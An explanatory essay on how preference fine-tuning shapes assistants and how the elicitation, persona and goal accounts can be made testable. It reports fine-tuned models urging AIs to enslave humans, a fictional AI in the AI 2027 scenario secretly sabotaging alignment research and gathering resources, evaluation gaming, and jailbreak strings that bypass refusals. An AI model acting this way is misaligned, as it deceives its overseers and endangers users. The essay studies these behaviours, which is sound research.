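# How to define "goal", "persona" and "elicitation" so that accounts of preference fine-tuning can be tested

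## What preference fine-tuning does, and three accounts of it

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, and train it further on judgements of which of two or more answers to a request is better. The practice became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and the leading developers have used versions of it since.

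Researchers disagree about what this training does to a model. On the elicitation account, it mainly makes the model's existing capabilities accessible. On the persona account, it selects and refines a character that the model could already simulate. On the goal account, it gives the model objectives that the model then pursues across situations. These accounts lead to different predictions about how an assistant will behave in situations it wasn't trained for. Whether researchers can test the accounts depends on how precisely they define "elicitation", "persona" and "goal".

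### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces a continuation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

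Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write or collect example answers, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token, with the same prediction loss as in pretraining. Preference fine-tuning works on whole answers. It requires only a judgment that one answer is better than another, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. The training also pushes the model away from the answers judged worse.

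The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the assistant with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The assistant produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the assistant's weights to raise the scores.

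The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%. The prompt closed part of the gap without changing any weights, and results like this make the elicitation account attractive. Both percentages reflect the combined effect of the supervised and preference stages.

Reward models are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. Under this assumption, if one answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer that answer about 73% of the time.

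Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes pairs of answers in which people have marked a winner and a loser. It raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and it makes the largest corrections where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss for one pair is

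−log σ( β log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref the frozen copy, σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β a number that the developer sets.

Newer recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems and no human preferences are used. Tülu 3 used roughly a million supervised examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computing budget for frontier models. A finished assistant's behaviour therefore reflects several stages of training and seldom shows the effect of the preferences alone.

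### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from preferences and DPO have the same mathematical aim. Both look for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, and π_ref the reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward of the answers that π gives. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. A larger β increases the penalty for a given divergence.

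Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the KL penalty, a model that maximised reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a recent version. For a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

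Suppose the reference model gives one good answer 1% of the time, that this answer's reward is 1 higher than every alternative's, and that β is 0.2. The exponential factor is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. The good answer's weight becomes 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, while the combined weight of the alternatives stays at 0.99. The good answer's new probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. It would be only 2.7% if β were 1, and more than 99% if β were 0.1.

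The multiplication cannot create an answer whose reference probability is exactly zero, but this excludes little, because language models give almost every string some tiny probability. With β still at 0.2, an answer that starts at one in a million reaches 50% if its reward advantage is about 2.8, meaning people prefer it 94% of the time. In practice, a training run would hardly ever sample such an answer, and so would hardly ever reward it. The formula describes the optimum, but not how, or whether, training reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also cautions that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

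### Three readings of one formula

Taken at face value, the solution reweights the reference model's answers by multiplying each one's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. It adds no answers that the reference model could not already produce. The elicitation account describes fine-tuning in this way.

Korbak and colleagues read the same line as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This reading leads to personas if we also assume that the reference model's answers come from a mixture of speakers, some careful, some careless, some malicious. Suppose a careful expert makes up 1% of the mixture and always gives the good answer, and no one else ever does. By the arithmetic above, fine-tuning raises the expert's share to 60%, and so conditions the model on a kind of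 speaker.

It is just as legitimate to call π* an optimizer of reward, since it is by construction the model that scores highest on the objective. Korbak and colleagues show that folding the KL penalty into the reward gives ordinary reward maximisation. More generally, the algebra of Rafailov and colleagues implies that any fine-tuned model that gives every answer some probability is exactly optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Any such model can therefore be described in terms of reward, whatever the training did.

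Korbak and colleagues prefer the Bayesian reading for two reasons. Reward maximisation without the penalty ruins the text, and some methods that pull a model towards a target distribution work about as well, though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They concede that the Bayesian reading leaves some regularities unexplained, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Their argument is a good one about why the recipe succeeds, but it does not settle what the trained network computes.

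The objective doesn't determine that either. Suppose training has raised the probability of the good answer from 1% to 60%. Perhaps one speaker in a hundred always gave that answer, and training increased that speaker's share of the mixture. Perhaps every speaker gave it 1% of the time, and training made each of them give it 60% of the time without changing the mixture. Or training may have built a new mechanism that estimates how a human judge would score each candidate answer and favours those with high scores. All of these networks give the same probabilities on this prompt, so they receive the same reward and penalty.

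The three accounts may predict different behavior on other prompts. If fine-tuning promoted one speaker, that speaker's other habits should appear too. If it improved one answer across all speakers, little else should change. If it built a mechanism for pleasing judges, that mechanism should keep steering the model toward whatever judges like, even on subjects where that differs from the truth. But the objective averages only over the training prompts, so it places no constraint on behavior outside them.

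### Who holds each account

The elicitation account entered the literature as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. Because all the fine-tuning was supervised, the results show that a model could do respectably in 2023 without preference training. They are at best indirect evidence about what preference training does when developers use it.

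Lambert holds a broader version and objects to the word "superficial". In the Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis that a team spends the season improving. One example is a small Allen Institute model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the developers redid the later training and left most of the pretraining untouched. As further support, Lambert says that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems with checkable answers improved a model more than millions of supervised examples did, but admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. In the 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter training than the compute-heavy kind that frontier models now receive. *Operationalising the Superficial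 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has since restated the hypothesis as a claim about the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

The fullest statement of the persona account is the persona selection model (PSM), which the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in *The Persona Selection Model* in February 2026. They don't claim the idea is original, and credit Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022), Hubinger et al. and Shanahan et al. (both 2023), Byrnes (2024) and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2025).

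The formal version in *The persona selection model* closely follows the Bayesian reading. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about whether the "Assistant" in a dialogue is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training episode then counts as evidence. If the training favours answer y to prompt x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer gain weight and the others lose it. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistants, and one predicts the finished system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

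Marks and colleagues also limit the claims they make for PSM. Under PSM, a model can still learn new abilities after pretraining, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. It can also have different personas in different contexts, and it can break character. Most importantly, Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's behaviour or whether some agency exists outside any persona. They also consider the strictest version, on which fine-tuning is only conditioning, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

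The goal account predates ChatGPT. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimize for anything itself. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might run an internal search for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this a mesa-objective, and it may differ from the objective the programmers trained the network on. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek either doors or red things, since both earn the same reward in training.

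Ngo and colleagues apply the idea to preference training in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence trained with human feedback will likely learn to plan towards its own goals, that these goals will extend beyond the situations it met in fine-tuning, and that they may not be the goals people wanted. This is a forecast about systems more capable than any that existed when they wrote. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes how training could produce such goals. Long training on tasks "bakes in" drives, such as a drive to understand the task clearly, because agents with those drives finish more tasks. The developer adds a written specification of goals and rules to these drives.

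It is much less clear which goals a model would end up with. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out several candidates, including the goals the developers intended, proxies that happen to earn reward, and instrumentally convergent goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any aim. The intended goals and the proxies would both score well in training, so training scores give little basis for predicting which of the two a model would learn. The scenario needed one outcome, so its writers had the AIs come to value instrumentally convergent goals for their own sake. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

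The accounts overlap. Marks and colleagues write that later training "elicits and refines" a persona, and the Assistant they describe has goals, as any character in a story does. Their account is therefore compatible with an assistant that pursues an aim with some persistence. They disagree with the goal account about whether that aim comes from a character that the base model could already simulate or from machinery that the later training built.

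### What an operational definition is

Resolving a dispute like that requires terms that people can apply by measuring. An operational definition names a measuring procedure and states which results count as evidence that the term applies and which count against it. For example, mineralogists test which of two minerals is harder by dragging a corner of each across a face of the other. If quartz scratches calcite and calcite does not scratch quartz, quartz is harder. Anyone can repeat the test, and the result could have been the opposite. Engineers often test hardness by pressing a diamond point into a surface and measuring the dent, which may not rank every pair of materials the same way as the scratch test. Anyone who reports that one material is harder than another therefore has to say which test they used.

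Hubinger and colleagues define goals in this way. A system's "behavioral objective" is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers objectives from observed behaviour, would recover. Nobody can do this perfectly, and as they acknowledge, the definition arguably gives everything an objective, including bricks and bottle caps. Anything can be said to have the objective of doing exactly what it does, so no observation would count against a bottle cap having a goal. Their maze example is closer to the scratch test, because it involves painting the doors blue, adding some red objects and watching where the agent goes.

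## How a loosely stated account comes to fit every result

If a definition of "goal" applies even to a bottle cap, no observation can count against an account built on it. Accounts can also become untestable in ways that are harder to notice, because supporters may decide what a result means only after seeing it, or may explain an awkward result with an extra assumption that nobody can check. They usually do this in good faith. One well-documented case is the argument over a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write unsafe code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

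### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant that had already gone through preference training, on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each exchange, the user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The training was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce these answers. The researchers then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the replies. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the replies were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some recommended that AIs enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

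In control runs, the insecure code had this effect only when users had not asked for it. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did a copy trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the users' messages to request it, for example for a computer security class.

The size of the effect varies a lot. A replication with Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 got a rate of about 6%, and one critic complained that the highest published rates came from hand-picked test questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports the effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it is less likely to be a quirk of supervised training, but that work doesn't test ordinary preference fine-tuning.

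*The persona selection model* presents emergent misalignment as evidence for the persona account. A person who secretly adds security holes to someone else's program is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may well be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on such examples therefore gives more weight to versions of the Assistant with these traits, which also behave badly outside coding. If the user asked for insecure code, supplying it follows instructions and reveals little about character. Developers now use this effect deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting.

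### Would the opposite result have counted too?

A commenter on the PSM post objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite result just as well. The commenter pointed out that secure programming is hard, and that most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm. If the fine-tuned model had stayed well behaved, a supporter could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless author, and counted this as a success for PSM. The commenter even argued that emergent misalignment should count against PSM. Malicious programmers are rare, so a model that becomes malicious after being trained on insecure code has apparently inferred that nearly everyone who writes such code is malicious, which is implausible.

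Marks replied that the trained model should be compared with the original model. If malicious authors write this kind of code more often than other authors do, training on it should make malicious behavior more common than it was before. This comparison accounts for how rare malicious authors were to begin with. Marks added that broadly malicious behavior is quite rare in these models, though more common than in the original.

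Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of authors are malicious, and that 50% of malicious authors and 10% of other authors would write code like the training examples. Out of 10,000 authors, 100 are malicious, and 50 of those would write such code. Of the 9,900 others, 990 would. The probability that someone who writes such code is malicious is therefore 50/1,040, or about 5%.

The reader is right that 5% is still a small share. Someone who writes insecure code is probably harmless, and a model that behaved well 95% of the time would fit PSM perfectly. But 5% is about five times the original 1%, and the share would have risen from any starting point, provided that malicious people write such code more often than others do. So Marks is right that PSM fixes the direction of the change in advance. On these assumptions, the prediction would have failed if the model had become no more malicious.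 PSM does not fix the size of the change, though, and with other guesses about who writes insecure code it could have accommodated a rise to 2% or to 60%.

The size is even harder to determine because the model saw thousands of examples. If each one counts as fresh evidence, each multiplies the odds of malice by five. The probability of malice is then about 5% after one example, 20% after two, 56% after three and over 99% after six. After 6,000 examples it should be almost certain, yet the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time, even on the selected questions. A supporter can reasonably say that similar examples from one dataset are far from independent evidence, or that malicious characters behave normally most of the time. But either reply adds a quantity that PSM does not specify, so a supporter can adjust it afterwards to match the observed rate.

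The direction isn't guaranteed either if there are more than two kinds of author. Suppose the 99% who aren't malicious consist of 9% who are careless and write such code 60% of the time, and 90% who are careful and write it 5% of the time. Their average is still 10%, so a single example raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 5%. But careless authors write such code slightly more often than malicious ones, so further examples eventually lower the probability of malice, and by the fourteenth it is back below 1%.

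This is why it was useful for the reader and Marks to argue about the training data. The reader maintained that untrained developers write insecure code every day, such as code that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. Marks estimated that about one in six examples in the dataset gives every user of a computer full access to a file, though nobody asked for that. Another example, for a health app, loads users' insurance details with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The model only fills in a few missing lines, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. Careless programmers make mistakes some of the time, so a vulnerability in every answer looks more like sabotage. Researchers could check this by sampling public code with similar flaws and estimating how often the programmer meant harm.

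Marks conceded that a null result would not have been strong evidence against PSM. This is consistent with treating a positive result as strong evidence for it. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 30% chance of occurring under PSM and a 3% chance under rival accounts. Observing it would favor PSM by ten to one, while failing to observe it would favor the rivals by only 97 to 70. But nobody wrote down the 30% beforehand, and it is easy to overestimate after the fact how strongly one's own account predicted the result. The reader made much the same complaint and asked for predictions that supporters commit to before they know the result.

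There is better evidence for the 3%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* notes that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, one whose design the researchers recorded in advance. Any account that did predict the result therefore deserves more credit. But the idea that models simulate characters had circulated since 2022, and it evidently had not led the surveyed experts to the right answer. One enthusiast for the idea has since called the result obvious in retrospect, while acknowledging that nobody guided by the theory ran the experiment first. Another commentator, who believes that training generalizes in ways nobody can foresee, also said that emergent misalignment was just the kind of thing one should expect. Since both say the result fits their very different views, it can't do much to decide between those views.

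Marks had stronger evidence in another experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model, again with supervised fine-tuning, to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those bird names is much more likely to be writing in the 19th century than someone who doesn't. The reader admitted that this result was harder to explain away, because one would have to suppose that a good number of people today use outdated bird names for fun, and the reader could not point to any. The result is also unusually specific. The country had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889, and it's hard to see why training that had merely disturbed the model would produce that number.

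### What the graders counted

Marks and the reader both assumed that the fine-tuned model had become misaligned, but others have questioned that label. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that its authors read through answers their own evaluation had classed as "misaligned" and found many that didn't seem to belong in that category. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning removed the model's restraint and did not make it malicious.

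The "unfiltered" reading can be tested. If fine-tuning only removes a filter, it should have little effect on a model that never had one, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in models without safety training. An unfiltered model would also be expected to go along with harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues reported that their model behaved differently from one that had learned to do so. Both findings count against the filter explanation as a complete account, but they don't show that every answer in the 20% was malicious. A rate that combines malicious, unrestrained and merely strange answers can rise for several reasons, and the persona account predicts only some of them.

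### When an extra assumption is legitimate

No experiment tests an account in isolation. As the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, a prediction follows from a theory together with many other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity implied. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and general relativity eventually explained the oddity without it.

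Astronomers had as much reason to propose the planet Vulcan as to propose Neptune, because they could look for it, even though it turned out not to exist. Karl Popper held that an added assumption is acceptable only if it leaves the theory at least as easy to refute as before. Imre Lakatos considered a series of changes. In one of his examples, an imaginary astronomer fails to find a predicted planet and proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable, but if none of them ever leads to a correct new prediction, they only adjust the theory to fit results that are already known.

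A rescuing assumption is one that somebody adds after a result to keep an account consistent with it. Readers can distinguish it from an ordinary auxiliary assumption by asking what else would be true if the added assumption were correct, and whether anyone can check.

### Behavior that doesn't look like a character's

Marks and colleagues list several kinds of behavior that are awkward for PSM because ordinary human characters don't behave that way. They attribute most of it to the model's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. To explain what would count against PSM, they imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have used the digits as part of a coded message to readers. Only the coded message would be a problem for PSM, because only then would the author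 be using the text for something other than portraying a character.

Models that can do advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Limited ability is a good, testable explanation for such mistakes. If a network can't count letters, it should get the count wrong whichever character it is playing. If it gave the right answer as a schoolteacher in a story and the wrong one as the Assistant, limited ability would not be the explanation.

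Self-contradiction is a harder case. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologized. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned two conflicting traits of the Assistant, being knowledgeable and answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. On this explanation, the model portrayed both traits but failed to combine them into a believable character.

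The explanation now relies on a limit in the model's ability to portray characters, and so far the only evidence of that limit is the odd behavior it is supposed to explain. One could look for separate evidence by asking the same model to write a scene about a knowledgeable teacher who tends to say "no" to easy questions. A convincing scene would count against the explanation. A simpler possibility is that training left the model with a habit of starting such answers with "No" and that no character is involved.

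The third kind of awkward behavior occurs when strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant is compliant. They think the string exploits a fault in the network and disrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant. But the search looks for strings that make an answer begin agreeably, and PSM leads one to expect that such an answer will continue agreeably.

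Independent evidence supports that last step, since models tend to continue in line with how an answer began even when the prompt contains no gibberish. Much less evidence supports the claim that the string damages the portrayal. A reader in the comments suggested that the string might instead work by persuasion, with the model taking it as a sign that the Assistant gives in to its desire to please. The string would then change the character itself, rather than impair the portrayal of an unchanged character as the post proposes. PSM is compatible with both explanations. Researchers could test them by checking whether the Assistant's other traits shift when the string is present.

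Some of PSM's flexibility also comes from the word "persona". Marks and colleagues state that behavior very different from that of any real human, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against PSM. But they count chatbots and video-game characters as personas, and a reader added the Tooth Fairy and automated weather stations, since the stations' text also ends up on the internet. If a weather station has a persona, it is hard to think of any text that the account would exclude. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view, places the changes made by later training "roughly within the space of existing personas". Without some limit on "roughly", a persona that matches nothing in the pretraining data could still count as a slightly larger departure from one that does.

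### Knowledge that was there all along

The elicitation account has the same problem with "knowledge" and "capabilities". Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of both during pretraining, but defined neither. They did conclude, more concretely, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model "sufficiently".

An early critic tried to refute that conclusion by arguing that supervised training on a small set of good answers can't ensure that a model's answers will be safe. Base models have learned to imitate dishonest and harmful writers as well as helpful ones, so the good answers could have come from a helpful writer or from a deceptive one who behaves well until something triggers a change. Another reader objected that the hypothesis was never about *ensuring* anything. The critic then conceded that the hypothesis left "sufficiently" undefined,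 and that someone satisfied with safe answers 80% of the time might well consider the hypothesis true.

The supporter and the critic were discussing different claims, one about where a model's abilities come from and the other about how reliably it behaves after a little training. Both could be right, because a model might learn all its chemistry in pretraining and still need many examples before it reliably refuses to help a poisoner.

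Even if the question is limited to where abilities come from, the elicitation account can still be defended against contrary evidence. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues (2025), in which small base models seemed to acquire an ability from scratch when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles. A supporter of the account can reply that the ability was latent and that nobody had found the right prompt for it. No list of failed prompts can rule this out, because there is always another prompt to try.

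Sampling more answers from a base model doesn't show whether it already had an ability unless there is a rule for how many samples are allowed. If at least one correct answer in ten attempts is enough, random guessing passes about 94% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options. With enough attempts, a model that gives every string some probability will eventually produce any answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to fix this with a restatement in terms of program length, which measures how much information someone has to add to elicit the ability.

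### Goals that explain success and failure alike

Any behavior maximizes some utility function, even a bottle cap's, so the claim that a model maximizes one is uninformative. Naming a particular goal helps but is not enough, because what a system does also depends on what it knows and can do. Suppose someone claims that preference fine-tuning has given an assistant the goal of winning its raters' approval. When the assistant flatters a user, its behavior seems to support the claim. When it annoys the user, one can say that it was seeking approval but misjudged what the user would like. Without a separate measurement of how well the assistant can predict people's reactions, both observations can be counted as support. Any goal can be defended in this way, so a test of goals has to measure ability independently.

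An account that allows for hidden goals can fit even more results. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional AI called Agent-4 secretly works against its developer but mostly does what it is told, partly because training has given it the habit of working on its tasks and partly because the developer would notice and correct it if it stopped being useful. An entirely loyal AI would also mostly do what it was told. One difference a developer could look for in the scenario is that Agent-4 deliberately does worse on the small part of alignment research that it expects to succeed. Researchers might notice the shortfall if they knew how well it could do on comparable work.

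It can be hard to tell where the persona and goal accounts disagree. A commenter speaking for the AI 2027 scenario asked Marks how its description of training differed from PSM. In the scenario, pretraining gives the model machinery for simulating authors. Training as an assistant then fixes some of the inputs to that machinery, so that the simulated author is always a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Later, long training on difficult tasks distorts this identity. For instance, the AI's idea of honesty becomes more lenient. The AI also starts gathering resources to be more helpful, and eventually gathers them for their own sake.

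Marks thought the first part matched PSM but couldn't tell whether the rest implied that personas explained less of the AI's behavior as training went on, or that the model was enacting an increasingly misaligned Assistant. Marks also asked whether gathering resources, if it had become a goal, was the Assistant's goal or the underlying model's. The commenter answered that it was the Assistant's, but considered the distinction misleading by that stage because training was making the model quite different from a text predictor.

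Marks had also understood the later stages as describing an alien agency that forms outside the character. The commenter said this was wrong and that it was the same Assistant throughout. Marks then compared the Assistant to the ancestral structure from which all mammal forelimbs derive, though they now look very different from it and from each other. Marks asked whether something might likewise derive from the Assistant while resembling no persona in the pretraining data. The commenter agreed that this was exactly the idea.

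They ended in agreement, but it's still unclear whether the scenario is a case of PSM or a counterexample to it. The AI in the scenario has a persona to the end if a persona is anything that develops out of the base model's machinery for simulating characters, but not if a persona has to resemble something in the pretraining data. Researchers would have to trace that machinery through training to apply the first definition, and compare the AI's behavior with that of known characters to apply the second. Watching for bad behavior would not be enough, as Marks pointed out in the same exchange, because power-seeking and the gaming of evaluations could come from a persona or from some other source of agency.

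A system could also pursue a goal that none of its personas has. *The persona selection model* gives the example of a model that developers train to keep users engaged. The model might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to another persona when boredom seems likely. Each persona could be interested only in the conversation. Someone who studied the personas one at a time would then find no goal of engagement, even though the system as a whole reliably kept people talking. Whether this supports the goal account depends on whether "the model" in "the model has a goal" means the system or a persona.

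### Questions to ask of any account

These disputes suggest some questions to ask when somebody claims that a result supports one of the three accounts:

1. What result would have counted against the account, and did anyone write that down before the experiment?
2. Does the prediction cover only the direction of a change, or also its size? If the size, where does the number come from?
3. Which model is the comparison with: the base model, or an assistant that had already been through preference training?
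4. If the explanation relies on an extra assumption, such as limited ability or a latent skill, what else should be true if that assumption is correct? Has anyone checked?
5. Could a person who rejects the account use its definitions of "persona", "capability" or "goal" and classify the same answers in the same way?
6. What would supporters of the other accounts have predicted for the same experiment?

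## Measuring elicitation by the information that must be added

A supporter of the elicitation account can always appeal to a prompt that nobody has tried, so testing the account requires a limit on how much help a model may receive before an ability counts as taught. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure that help in bits. If a few thousand bits of added material make a base model good at solving school mathematics problems, the model must already have contained most of what it needed to solve them, because a few thousand bits could hardly hold that much.

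### Task complexity

The definition starts from a task, T = (X, Y, p, S). X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs, p a probability distribution over the inputs, and S a function that scores an output for a given input. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program P takes an input and returns an output, and its score is its average result on inputs drawn from p:

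score_T(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ]

The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of word problems on its own would have to include everything needed to read English, plan a calculation and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional complexity is the same quantity for programs that can also read a model's weights, θ, free of charge:

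C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P_θ is the program P with access to θ. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program took ten billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it, the model would contain all but 5,000 of the ten billion bits.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits are enough to reach the score δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretrained models are (b, δ)-adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many useful tasks that are complex without a model. This version does not contain the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues left undefined.

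### Counting the bits

No procedure can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore build many programs and measure the length and score of each. Any program that reaches δ sets an upper bound on the complexity. The programs are Python scripts, and existing software libraries count as part of the computer, so the length covers only the script and the data stored with it. The researchers build programs in three ways:

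1. **From training data.** The program stores a compressed set of examples. When it runs, it decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
2. **From adapter weights.** The researchers fine-tune a small set of extra weights in advance and store those in the program, usually at 16 bits per weight.
3. **From prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts it before every question. The model's weights stay as they are.

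All the fine-tuning in these programs is supervised. They compress examples with the model itself, using arithmetic coding, which stores a text in about −log₂ q bits if the model gives that text probability q. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits, so examples to which the model already gives a high probability need few bits.

The last step is to plot each program's length and score, and discard any program outscored by another of the same length or shorter. The remaining points form a curve of the best score found at each length. The shortest programs on the curve use prompts, the middle ones use stored examples, and the longest use adapters.

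### What the curves look like

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The script that runs an unadapted model already takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required about 1,400 more, equivalent to 176 characters of uncompressed text. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, and far longer programs barely improved on that. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

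The researchers also compared Olmo 3 7B at three stages. With random weights, no program got the model above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After all the later training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. In effect, later training had put into the weights the information that the base model's program had to supply.

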